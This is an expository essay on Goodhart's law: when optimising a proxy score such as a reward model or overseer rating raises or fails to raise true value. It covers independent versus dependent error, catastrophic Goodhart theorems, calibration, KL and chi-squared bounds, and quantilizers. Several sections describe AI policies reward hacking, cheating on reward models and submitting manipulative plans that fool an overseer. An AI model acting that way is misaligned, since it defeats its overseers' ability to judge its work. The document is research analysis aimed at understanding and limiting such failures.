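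For example, suppose a teacher is willing to work ten hours on a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The school asks for five hours on basic skills and five on creative thinking, and values the result at the square root of the product of the hours, which is 5. Any bonus for test scores makes her spend all ten hours on basic skills, and the value falls to zero. The school therefore does better with a fixed salary than with a bonus for the part of the job it can measure.

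This harm can occur even when no property is harmful in itself. Basic skills add to both the score and the true value, while creative thinking adds only to the true value. If the two properties were independent in a pool of teachers, selecting teachers from it by score could not lower average true value. Here, more of one means less of the other because both take time from the same ten hours. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet nail factories to make a related point about causal structure. The factories had targets for the number of nails and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, although the nails' value also depended on their size and strength.

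Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that rewards for one task become less desirable as competing tasks become harder to measure. They suggest grouping the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. This could be one reason a publication might pay freelance writers by the word but staff reporters a salary.

### Gaming and improvement

Some of the things people do to raise a score also improve what it measures. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models people's responses to a published decision rule as gaming and looks for rules that stay accurate despite it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that this overlooks an important possibility, since a student can respond to a test by studying as well as by cheating. They ask when a grading rule can make the student study.

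In their classroom example, the teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds three points to one. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds four points to the total, and an hour of cheating or copying adds three. If marks rise linearly with effort, studying raises the grade most as long as each mark makes up more than a third of it.

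A property that raises several measures at once has a larger weight in their sum, so improvement can be the most efficient way to raise the sum even when gaming is the most efficient way to raise each measure alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example, a restaurant platform. An owner can buy fake reviews to raise the ratings or pay people to check in to raise the number of visitors, but better food raises both.

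Now suppose an hour of studying adds only one point to each mark. A student can get the same two marks with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to raise them further. No grading rule that rewards higher marks can make this student study, whatever weights the teacher chooses.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. For each wanted activity, they calculate the least effort, in any mix of activities, that would raise every measure at least as much as one hour of that activity. If that effort is less than an hour, a rational agent never does the wanted activity. If it is exactly an hour, some weighted sum of the measures makes the agent spend all available effort on the wanted activity. They find the weights by linear programming and extend the result to mixtures of several wanted activities. If no weighted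 sum works, no more complicated rule that rewards higher measures works either.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each measure. It also assumes that everyone optimises perfectly, which real students don't.

A pass mark affects people differently depending on how close they are to it. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), improvement takes more effort but is certain to work, while manipulation takes less effort but may fail. In every equilibrium of the model, people close to the threshold choose manipulation, because they need only a small increase and manipulation has a good chance of providing it. If the overseer's plans came from such people, the plans that only just passed would be the ones to suspect.

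Repeated assessment may make gaming less attractive. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) considers an unlimited series of assessments and compares agents that never game with agents that never improve. In its simulations, never gaming was the best of the randomly mixed strategies.

### When a property predicts true value without causing it

Whether an author improves a plan or games the rating depends on what causes true value. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that scores software engineers by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. In either case the company can select good engineers by their contributions. But if the company tells applicants about the rule and they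 contribute more in response, their skill improves only if contributing causes skill.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule produces as the average true value after people respond to it minus the average before. They say the rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise. The definition depends on what would happen to the same people if they changed, and data on people who haven't changed may not be enough to determine that.

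Even a score based only on an effect of skill can lead to improvement. In a version of an example by Miller and colleagues, practice raises skill, skill raises contributions, and the company scores contributions alone. Each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. An applicant can raise practice by p and contributions by q, including contributions of no real merit. The result depends on whether doing both together saves effort:

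| Cost of raising practice by p and contributions by q | Change in score U | Change in skill V |
|---|---|---|
| ½(1.25p² + 1.25q² − 1.5pq), cheaper together | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| ½(p² + q²), no interaction | +1 | 0 |
| ½(1.25p² + 1.25q² + 1.5pq), dearer together | +1.25 | −0.75 |

In the first row, practice makes contributing easier, so applicants practise more even though the company doesn't measure practice. In the last row, the two compete, as basic skills and creative thinking did for the teacher.

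In this example, the company's score is skill plus an independent error. Selecting high scorers from the original applicants therefore can't lower average skill, and each extra point of score corresponds to an average of 0.67 more points of skill. But once applicants respond to the selection rule, skill can rise, stay the same or fall.

Designing a rule that brings about improvement therefore requires causal knowledge, as Miller and colleagues show. Suppose an analyst knows which variables are directly linked but not which way the causation runs, and has a procedure that always either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. To find the direction of a link between A and B, the analyst treats B as the true value and makes every change except a change to A too difficult. A causes B if the procedure finds a rule, and B causes A if it finds none. Running the procedure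 once for each link recovers the whole causal graph, which is generally impossible from observational data alone.

The proof assumes that if A causes B, some change to A raises the average of B. This fails when B equals A multiplied by independent noise with mean zero, because A then affects how widely B varies but not its average. Miller and colleagues stress that they haven't shown good incentives are impossible to design, since experiments can reveal causal directions. Kleinberg and Raghavan avoid the difficulty by assuming that the evaluator already knows which activities are worthwhile. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), later work in this area also has to make assumptions about the causal structure.

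The same problem can arise for a model that learns from data. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that learning without taking the causal structure into account leads to misalignment between the proxy and the true goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, in which a hidden factor affects two variables; a new structure they call mirror confounding; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

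To add confounding to the overseer's example, suppose an author's unrecorded experience determines a plan's true value. The same experience, together with independent noise of equal variance, determines how fluent the plan is. Among existing plans, one extra point of fluency predicts half a point of true value, so a model trained on those plans would learn to reward fluency. If an optimiser then rewrites a plan to make it more fluent, the score rises, but the plan's true value stays the same because the author's experience hasn't changed.

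## Arguments for and against independence

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa published their theorems about independent error in two posts in May 2023, before the paper with Garriga-Alonso. In the first post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, they called independence a "really strong" assumption and said that real plans violate it. In the comments, readers argued with them about whether it was reasonable even as a starting point. Several of these arguments can be tested with the models from earlier sections.

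### Good plans and impressive plans

One of the two authors defended the independence assumption by separating two kinds of properties that raise an overseer's rating of a plan. Some, such as a real solution to the problem of shutting down an AI system, raise the rating because they make the plan good. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise it for no good reason. The author thought it reasonable, in a toy model, to treat the two kinds as independent and additive.

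In the property model, the error is generally independent of true value only if the overseer credits every useful property with exactly the value it adds, and the two kinds of property are unrelated across the pool.

A reader doubted that a model of scores as true value plus independent error holds under strong optimisation. When a complicated system is disturbed only slightly, its response is roughly a weighted sum of many small effects, so additive scores are natural. Someone who studies such a system closely may also account for everything except an independent remainder. But strong optimisation pushes plans far beyond small disturbances.

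Drake Thomas replied that additivity isn't an assumption, because the error X is defined as U − V, the proxy score minus the true value. This definition guarantees that U = V + X, but the argument from impressive properties also requires X to be independent of V. If an optimistic tone raised every rating by a fifth, it would add two points to a plan worth 10 and nothing to a plan worth 0, so the error would depend on true value. Thomas agreed that independence was a strong assumption but expected similar results under much weaker ones. Kwa's counterexample, with noise only at middling levels of true value, showed that one of these weaker assumptions was insufficient.

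*When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives its own reasons to expect dependence. Complicated plans tend to have larger effects on the world and are harder to evaluate, so V and X would both vary more among them. But some very good plans might be easier to evaluate, because a computer can check a formal proof efficiently.

If complexity increases the spread of both V and X, it acts like the common factor in the jointly elliptical pool, where top-rated plans were better on average than under independence but occasionally terrible. If good plans are easier to evaluate, errors can be smaller for good plans than for bad ones, a pattern under which strict selection picked bad plans. Easier evaluation helps if the overseer acts on it, for example by rejecting any plan without a checked proof.

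Another reader pointed out that people judge research partly by where it comes from. If they mark down machine-written papers, a machine-written paper with a high rating must have made up the lost points, and may differ a lot from the usual highly rated paper. With independent error, though, a fixed two-point penalty has the same effect as raising the threshold for those papers by two points. If the errors are normal and the two groups of papers are otherwise alike, the machine-written papers that pass are better on average than the human ones. The usual relation between rating and quality fails to hold only if the machine makes up the points with properties that human authors don't use.

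### Are extreme errors specialised?

The author who had defended independence also argued, for the largest errors only, that whatever makes an overseer irrationally approve of a plan is probably specialised for doing so. Very persuasive rhetoric, or a trick that makes her type a huge number into the rating box, is unlikely to also have a huge effect on the plan's true value. The author was less confident of the converse, that properties with a huge effect on true value do not affect the error.

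The author made this argument in reply to a reader who thought that elliptical distributions were a weaker assumption than independence. The author accepted that an elliptical pool could arise if every property affected both V and X, in all proportions and by heavy-tailed amounts, but found this less natural than specialised tricks.

If the author is right about specialisation, catastrophic Goodhart doesn't require full independence. Suppose flattery has a power-law tail, while sound reasoning and clear writing are normal. The overseer still overrates clear writing, so her error depends on true value. But extreme ratings come from flattery, which is independent of the other two properties, so the average true value of plans with those ratings returns to the pool's average. Theorem 5's comparison works here because the heavy-tailed part of the error is independent of everything else, and the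 rest has light tails. This supports the author's remark that the reasons behind the proof extend to other cases. Those reasons don't extend to a pool in which weak authors flatter on a larger scale, because extreme ratings then come disproportionately from weak plans.

Theorem 6, the optimistic result that true value is unlimited if the error is light-tailed, fails if the overseer's errors merely become smaller for excellent plans. Independence is therefore a safer simplification in the pessimistic theorem than in Theorem 6.

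A further comment suggested removing heavy tails by averaging many evaluations with independent errors, though its author thought such evaluations would be very hard to obtain. Averaging shrinks a power-law tail but doesn't remove it. If one rater's error exceeds x with probability 1/x², the average error of 100 raters exceeds a large x with probability of about 1/(100x²), because a single rater who is wrong by 100x is enough. Taking the median reduces the probability of a large error faster as x grows. With three raters, the median error exceeds x only if at least two raters' errors do, which has a probability of about 3/x⁴. Neither method helps if the same trick works on every rater.

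### The charge of circularity

The reader who had proposed elliptical distributions suspected circular reasoning, since the authors seemed to have chosen independence because it produces Goodhart's law. One author denied assuming the conclusion but acknowledged that they had proved an easier case before more realistic ones. The author added that even the easier proof had been painful, and that they had published partly to get feedback.

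Independence alone doesn't produce Goodhart's law. If the error is independent but normally distributed, expected true value grows without limit as the proxy score rises. The bad result therefore comes from heavy-tailed error, and the argument isn't circular.

The reader's stronger complaint was that nobody had shown that a realistic measure has independent error. The same complaint would apply to any weaker condition, such as the existence of some function f(U, V) of the rating U and the true value V that is independent of V. Without limits on f, that condition excludes almost nothing. For example, let f be a plan's percentile rank by rating among plans with the same true value. If ratings are continuous, this rank is uniformly distributed at every level of V, so it is independent of V however badly the overseer rates. The condition is only meaningful if f must have a simple form, such as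 U − V.

The complaint also applies to later work by Majka and El-Mhamdi. They call their formalisation "independence-free" in its subtitle, but their result for dependent normal variables assumes joint normality, which must also be justified.

Assuming independence also has the advantage of making a bad result more surprising. One author explained that earlier papers had already shown how pursuing one goal can damage another when the two conflict. Thomas and Kwa wanted to know whether optimisation could fail even when nothing about the error worked against true value. Theorem 5 shows that it can fail in the sense of producing no gain in true value.

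A commenter objected to calling this outcome catastrophic, because it leaves true value where it started. The theorem's guarantee against harm depends on independence, so a developer would be wrong to read it as proof that even the worst case does no harm and go "full speed ahead". The author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The author also argued that the starting point may be terrible, because a random choice among the actions open to a very capable system could be a global catastrophe. The author considered conflicts between proxy and goal more important overall than the case the posts had analysed.

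### Outside the proxy's home domain

A reviewer of the post thought independent error was implausible because people choose a proxy based on how it behaves in ordinary circumstances, and it may behave differently elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifeless imitations of people than real ones. An expert can usually judge a proposal for AI safety research, but not if it contains manipulation too clever for any human to resist. The reviewer didn't expect such failures to resemble independent noise. Leo Gao, the first author of the reward-model experiments described earlier, also thought catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from dependent error than from independent heavy-tailed error.

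Suppose 999 plans in 1,000 are ordinary. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, and each rating is the true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The remaining plan is manipulative. Its true value follows the same distribution, but its rating is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and is independent of its true value.

| Threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
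|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that pass | 1 in 27 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 720,000 |
| Average true value | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Among the ordinary plans, the error in the ratings is exactly independent of true value, and in the whole pool ratings correlate with true value at 0.89. Average true value still returns to zero, because nearly all the plans that pass a threshold of 6 are manipulative. It would keep rising if the pool had no manipulative plans. The reviewer also raises the possibility that rating and true value are negatively correlated among the manipulative plans, in which case the average would fall below zero.

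### Is U − V an artificial quantity?

Thomas and Kwa conceded in the post that the world might naturally contain pairs of U and V, and that their difference might be an artificial construction. In November 2023, in a discussion of biased human ratings, another reader developed this point. The reader argued that anyone can take two arbitrary functions and call their difference an error, even though writing U = V + X suggests that the true value is present everywhere in the proxy and only disturbed by error. With arbitrary functions, the error is much more likely than the true value to be large where the proxy is highest, which the reader took as a sign that error and true value are dependent.

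It isn't such a sign, because an independent heavy-tailed error is also large where the proxy is highest. The reader's conclusion is still correct. If U and V are unrelated, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,V)=\mathrm{Cov}(U-V,\,V)=-\mathrm{Var}(V),$$

so a regression of the error on true value has a slope of −1. If U and V have equal variances, the correlation between X and V is −0.71, which is far from independence. Selecting on such a proxy is like holding a lottery. It leaves average true value unchanged at every threshold, whatever the tails.

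Kwa answered that two arbitrary functions are not a typical case. If designers train a proxy to approximate true value, the two correlate because of features in the data, not by coincidence. He gave the error two natural sources:

- parts of V that U doesn't capture, perhaps because they appear only outside the training data
- parts of U that aren't in V, such as ways to trick the overseer.

This supports treating the error X as a meaningful quantity, but only tricks are compatible with X being independent of the true value V. If the proxy U doesn't capture part of V, that part is missing signal in Nalewaik's sense, and it pushes the slope of X on V below zero.

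### If the rating is a best estimate

In a comment under the original post, one of the authors gave another reason to study X. The author argued that U is "some estimator's best estimate", not just a variable that correlates with V, so its errors should have useful properties, as residuals do in statistics.

They do, but independence of true value isn't one of them, as with the survey respondents described earlier who gave their best estimates. Call an overseer's ratings *calibrated* if the plans she rates u have an average true value of u, so that E[V | U = u] = u. Her error is then uncorrelated with her rating, and

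$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,V)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,\,U-X)=-\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

So no imperfect rating can be both a best estimate and true value plus independent error.

Statisticians call measurement error *classical* when it is independent of the true quantity, as when a bathroom scale's readings vary around a person's real weight. *Berkson* error, which Joseph Berkson described in 1950, is independent of the recorded quantity. For example, if a nurse sets a pump to 10 millilitres, the dose the patient receives may vary around 10. The error in a calibrated rating is like Berkson error, although calibration only requires its mean, not its whole distribution, to be the same at every rating.

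Suppose true value has a variance of 1, the overseer's error is independent of it with a variance of 4, and both are normal with mean zero. Only a fifth of the variance of her ratings comes from true value, so she can calibrate them by dividing by 5:

| | Raw rating U | Calibrated rating U/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the error | 4 | 0.8 |
| Covariance of the error with true value | 0 | −0.8 |
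| Covariance of the error with the rating | 4 | 0 |
| Average rating of the best of 100 plans | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Average true value of that plan | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The calibrated rating's error has a correlation of −0.89 with true value, but this strong dependence does no harm. Selecting by either rating gives the same plan, and the calibrated rating also correctly predicts that plan's average true value.

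With heavy-tailed error, calibration changes the choice too. Return to the equal mix of good (V = +1) and bad (V = −1) plans, with an independent error that is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². Ratings below 2 all belong to bad plans. For higher ratings,

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{3u^2+1}{u^3+3u},$$

which is 0.93 at a rating of 2, 0.29 at 10 and 0.03 at 100. An overseer who knew this would prefer a plan rated 2 to one rated 100.

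More generally, plans whose calibrated rating is at least t have an average true value of at least t. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore can't affect a calibrated rating that has no upper limit, however heavy its tails are. If U were a best estimate, as the author supposes in the reply, the outcome in Theorem 5 could not happen.

### The optimizer's curse

In the table above, the winning plan's raw rating exceeds its true value by 4.5 points on average. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of gap the optimizer's curse. They showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent standard normal error, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

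Let a be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then a scores at least as high as b, and its true value is no higher, so the error of a is at least as large as the error of b. The true values alone determine which option is b, so if each error has mean zero whatever the true values are, the error of b averages zero. The error of a therefore averages zero or more.

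This argument assumes that the measure is unbiased, but it doesn't require the error to be independent of true value. It shows that the winning plan's true value tends to fall short of its score, which doesn't mean that choosing the plan does harm. In the example with normal distributions, searching through more plans raises the winner's true value, but the shortfall grows four times as fast.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates, which pull each score towards what the evaluator expected beforehand. Dividing the ratings by 5 does this. The adjustment can also change the ranking if some plans are harder to evaluate than others. For example, if true values are standard normal in two groups of plans, a plan rated 6 in a group with an error variance of 4 has an expected true value of 1.2. A plan rated 3 in a group with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected true value of 2, so the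 overseer should prefer the plan with the lower rating.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, calculates such estimates for several independent errors. In one example, the error is normal, with a standard deviation drawn separately for each action from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. Expected true value is highest at moderate scores and returns to the prior average at very high ones. This agrees with Theorem 5, because mixing the normal errors produces a subexponential tail that shrinks roughly like e^(−3.3x^(2/3)).

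In another of the team's examples, the errors cluster around −1, 0 and +1, and expected true value repeatedly rises and falls as the score increases. If true values run from −0.5 to 0.5, a score of 0.45 usually belongs to a good action with almost no error, while a score of 0.55 usually belongs to a bad action with an error near +1. An agent that knows the error distribution can allow for this and choose the action with the highest expected true value.

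### Can anyone know the right correction?

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, because the argument assumes that the reasoner's prior is correct. A weaker version assumes only that one of the reasoner's hypotheses is true, which Demski calls the *realizability* assumption. He thinks even this is unrealistic, because the world is much more complicated than any model that a small part of it can use. A Bayesian overseer could therefore repeatedly see her estimates turn out too high, update on every case, and still not remove the bias.

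Demski puts more trust in calibration learned from experience, where no systematic adjustment up or down would improve the estimates. But extreme scores are rare, so there is little experience of them to learn from. Suppose the overseer in the example with manipulative plans calibrates her ratings on a random sample of 1,000 plans. She sees about one manipulative plan and concludes that each rating point corresponds to about 0.8 points of true value. She would then expect plans rated 6 or more to have a true value of at least 4.8, but their actual average is 0.1.

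Demski also examines Stuart Armstrong's proposal to represent uncertainty about the goal explicitly and maximise a weighted average of several candidate goals. He asks why a mixture of slightly wrong goals should be safer than one of them. If the true goal has a weight of 0.4, and an optimiser can fully satisfy either that goal or all the others, it will choose the others because their combined weight is 0.6. Armstrong replied that this assumes value is roughly proportional to resources. If the true goal loses value steeply once something essential is missing, its losses will probably be limited. Demski agreed that a guarantee needs further assumptions but wasn't sure he wanted to make them about resources.

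The *AISC team report* describes a similar difficulty. An agent that lacks the ideal beliefs must use estimated ones, so its estimate of expected true value is itself a proxy. Maximising that estimate favours actions about which the agent is too optimistic. Beliefs about the quality of those beliefs would have the same problem one level up. The actions that look best also tend to be far from the cases for which the designers have data, so the prior is especially important. The team still hopes that one level of Bayesian reasoning reduces the error.

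Demski and the team are interested in *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of options instead of always taking the best-looking one. Demski likes that a quantilizer can optimise harder when there is more certainty about the goal. The team had not finished testing such methods when it published its report.

### The authors' later view

In the November 2023 discussion, Kwa called the independence assumption probably the biggest weakness of the original post, but he still thought it possible to prove something by assuming unbiased error instead. By May 2024 he was more pessimistic, writing in a discussion of the results on KL penalties that independence was "required and pretty unrealistic" and that no obvious weaker condition would do.

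Kwa still expected error to have a heavier tail than true value by default. He pointed out that Goodhart's law is common in practice and that most measures work only because people notice and fix their failures. He also noted that reinforcement learning systems that exploit flaws in a reward often reach very high scores. Errors might stay smaller than true value if the reward model were as capable as the policy and kept receiving new data.

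But he no longer thought the tails alone determined the result. If error depends on true value, the result depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extreme error are. He doubted that an outcome people had overrated by ten trillion points would be especially good, so he advised against training AI systems to maximise a fixed, heavy-tailed reward. The person he was answering concluded that without independence one can predict effectively nothing. That goes too far, because some predictions hold even when error depends on true value. Selection can't lower average true value if better options are at least as likely to pass as worse ones, and high ratings don't disappoint on average if they are calibrated.

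Kwa and colleagues take the same position in the paper as Kwa does in the comments. In the section on independence, they note that their first three theorems don't need the assumption, while Theorems 4 to 6 do. They leave weaker assumptions to future work and warn that the intuitively obvious ones make the statements false. Their evidence is Kwa's counterexample, but once corrected, it shows only that Theorem 6 can fail without independence.

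Kwa and colleagues also describe how training could create a tradeoff between quality and error. In their toy model, a policy with a fixed limit on KL divergence can improve its answers, cheat more often or cheat more severely. Suppose that under the reference policy, true value is standard normal and the chance of an error of size s is about 1/s³. Suppose also that the policy being trained now has an average true value of 1 and cheats 10% of the time, with an error of 1,000. Additional KL divergence then raises the average score at a rate of about 1 point per nat if the policy uses it to improve quality, 50 if it cheats more often and 330 if it cheats more severely. Reducing quality therefore lowers the score least for each nat it frees, and Kwa and colleagues think average true value would probably end up near its starting level.

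They suggest that it may be possible to build reward models whose errors are "orthogonal to human preferences", so that very high scores don't come with lower true value. Designers would then aim for independence instead of assuming that existing measures have it. Zero correlation between error and true value would not be enough, as the pool in three lines showed.

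## Guarantees that need only correlation

Independence is hard to verify because it requires the error to have the same distribution at every level of true value. Correlation is easier to estimate, since a designer can score a sample of ordinary options and ask experts to judge the true value of each. If U and V are positively correlated in that sample, the designer can count on a modest gain in true value from mild selection, but not on any gain from strong selection.

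### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer chooses a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and looking for a score that tracks the goal under that behaviour. For a few self-driving cars in ordinary traffic, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. They call U a correlated proxy if its correlation r with V is above zero when a reference policy π₀ chooses the options. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower average true value than π₀.

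The definition excludes optimising −V, which would also lower true value, because −V was never a reasonable proxy. It also excludes mediocre results that are no worse than the reference. Catastrophic Goodhart narrowly fails to meet the definition because it leaves average true value where it started. The definition does cover the traffic example, in which simulated cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

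### A bound from the correlation

Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under π₀. The regression used earlier to split the error then becomes U = rV + W, where the remainder W is uncorrelated with V and has a variance of 1 − r². Taking averages under a new policy π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[W]}{r}.$$

The designer can observe the average score. The danger is that π has raised W instead of V. To limit this, let L = π/π₀ be the factor by which the new policy multiplies an option's probability. Since W averages zero under π₀, its average under π is E_{π₀}[(L − 1)W]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of W times that of L. The variance of L is known as the chi-squared divergence, χ², so

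$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\right).$$

This is the main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires finite variances and a policy that does only things π₀ might do, but it assumes nothing else about how error and true value are related.

Suppose an overseer's ratings are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with true value. If she keeps the top half of the plans, L is 2 for those plans and 0 for the rest, so the divergence is 1. In general, keeping a fraction α gives a divergence of 1/α − 1.

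| Plans kept | χ² | Average U | Largest possible average of W | Guaranteed V | V if U and V are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Top quarter | 3 | 1.27 | 1.04 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | 1.80 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top thousandth | 999 | 3.37 | 19.0 | −19.5 | 2.69 |

The guarantee peaks at about 0.30 standard deviations, when she keeps a little under a third of the plans. It disappears by the time she keeps only the top tenth.

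Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]\;\ge\;r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]^2}.$$

This bound raises the guarantee for the top half from 0.25 to 0.28, but it reaches zero at the same point as the first bound. For normal ratings with a correlation of 0.8, that point is the top 11%. A correlation of 0.9 moves it to the top 4%, and 0.99 to the top 0.2%. If the correlation is below about 0.60, no threshold gives a guarantee. The ratings in the example with reasoning, writing and flattery have a correlation of 0.55, so they get no guarantee.

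### Typical options and rare ones

The guarantee disappears because an error confined to a few options has little effect on the correlation. Suppose true value rises by 1.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of rating, except that every plan in the top tenth by rating loses 2.47 standard deviations of true value. The correlation is still 0.8, yet the plans in the top tenth are on average slightly worse than a plan picked at random. This is the lowest average the top tenth can have with normally distributed ratings and a correlation of 0.8.

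A smaller group of options can share a larger error without changing the correlation. At r = 0.8, the remainder W can average up to 1.8 in the top tenth, 19 in the top thousandth and 600 in the top millionth. The average rating of the plans kept rises only from 1.8 to 3.4 to 4.9 across the same cutoffs. Checking a larger random sample of plans doesn't help much, because it makes the estimate of r more precise but doesn't change the bound.

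The pool of good and worthless plans in three lines, whose correlation is 0.51, is a worst case in this sense. Selecting the plans rated 12 lowers average true value by one standard deviation, the most the sharper bound allows.

If no rating is negative, the overseer can choose each plan with a probability proportional to its rating, and a positive correlation between rating and true value then always raises average true value. The change is Cov(U, V)/E[U]. Adding 12 points to every rating in the three-line pool makes them 22, 24 and 0, so she picks a good plan 65% of the time instead of 50%, and average true value rises from 5 to 6.5. But this is very weak selection, because a plan rated 10 is only twice as likely to be chosen as a plan rated 5.

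A chi-squared penalty leads to a similar rule, in which the optimal weight on an option is zero below some cutoff score and rises linearly above it. With a KL penalty, the weight rises exponentially with the score.

### Why a small KL divergence guarantees less

KL divergence can't replace χ² in the bound. Both are averages over the new policy's choices, but KL averages log L and χ² averages L − 1. If the new policy makes an option a million times as likely, log L for that option is about 14, while L − 1 is about a million. The Cauchy–Schwarz step needs only the variance of W, which the correlation determines. A similar step for KL would need W to have a light tail, and a correlation gives no information about tails.

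The first three theorems of Kwa and colleagues, which don't assume independence, show how much a KL penalty can miss when scores are heavy-tailed. Theorem 1 uses the construction described earlier, which raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. For example, suppose a score under the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so that its average is 1.5, and let c = 10:

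| Threshold t | Reference outputs above t | New policy's outputs above t | Gain in average U | KL divergence (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The gain is about 17 standard deviations of the original score in every row. As t rises, the policy produces extreme outputs less often, its KL divergence falls towards zero, and its chi-squared divergence grows very large.

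Theorem 2 covers light-tailed quantities. Their average can rise only a limited amount at a given KL divergence, and almost not at all when the divergence is close to zero. If V is standard normal under the reference policy, a divergence of d nats can raise its average by at most √(2d), which is 1.45 in the first row, 0.55 in the second and 0.02 in the last.

The limit applies only to improvement in true value. If V has a heavy lower tail, Theorem 1 applied to −V shows that a policy with almost no KL divergence can lower average true value by any amount.

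Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which write a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The construction multiplies the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its score, then gives each next token its conditional probability under the new distribution of texts. This works because appending a token has a deterministic result and the reward depends only on the finished text. The divergence between the original and new distributions of texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so generating the text token by token adds no further divergence.

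Training might not find such a policy. In the second row of the table, the reference policy produces an output above 1,000 once in a billion attempts, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples may never come across one. If it did, the huge reward would stand out in the training records.

The theorems don't determine how true value changes during training either, because the penalised objective has no maximum when the score is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case true value might grow too. They are more worried about designs that pass the average reward through a function with a ceiling before subtracting the penalty. Near the ceiling, extra reward adds almost nothing to the objective, so the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence, and true value returns to the reference level.

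A bounded or light-tailed reward would rule out the construction, but Kwa and colleagues point out that such a reward can misstate the goal. For example, if a designer clips the profits that a stock-trading agent receives as reward, the agent has no reason to consider huge gains or losses.

### Capping the ratio

The policies in the table make extreme outputs between 10⁵ and 10¹³ times as likely as before. A direct cap on L, often called a cap on the odds ratio, excludes such policies. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, have this cap built in. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top tenth of what the reference policy would do makes no option more than ten times as likely.

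With a cap of 10, the share of outputs scoring above 1,000 can rise from one in a billion to at most one in 100 million. The average score can rise by at most 1.7, compared with 15 in the table. A cap of k also keeps the chi-squared divergence at or below k − 1, so the bound from correlation applies.

The cap limits harm without assuming any correlation. If the reference policy causes average damage D, and damage is never negative, the capped policy causes at most kD on average, because no harmful option has become more than k times as likely. This is reassuring only if the reference policy is safe enough. If it causes a disaster once in a million attempts, a policy with a cap of 1,000 could cause one once in a thousand.

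The cap also has to apply to complete outputs. If a designer lets the probability of each token rise by only 1%, the probability of a text of 1,000 tokens can still rise about 21,000-fold.

### Behaviour over many steps

Small changes can add up in the same way for an agent that acts repeatedly. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients and whose proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step keeps every decision close to the reference policy's but eventually takes blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

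They therefore measure divergence between *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions it goes through over time, with later steps counting for less. They prove that almost no penalty on individual decisions can guarantee anything about true reward in general. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing individual decisions is equivalent to penalizing divergence between occupancy measures.

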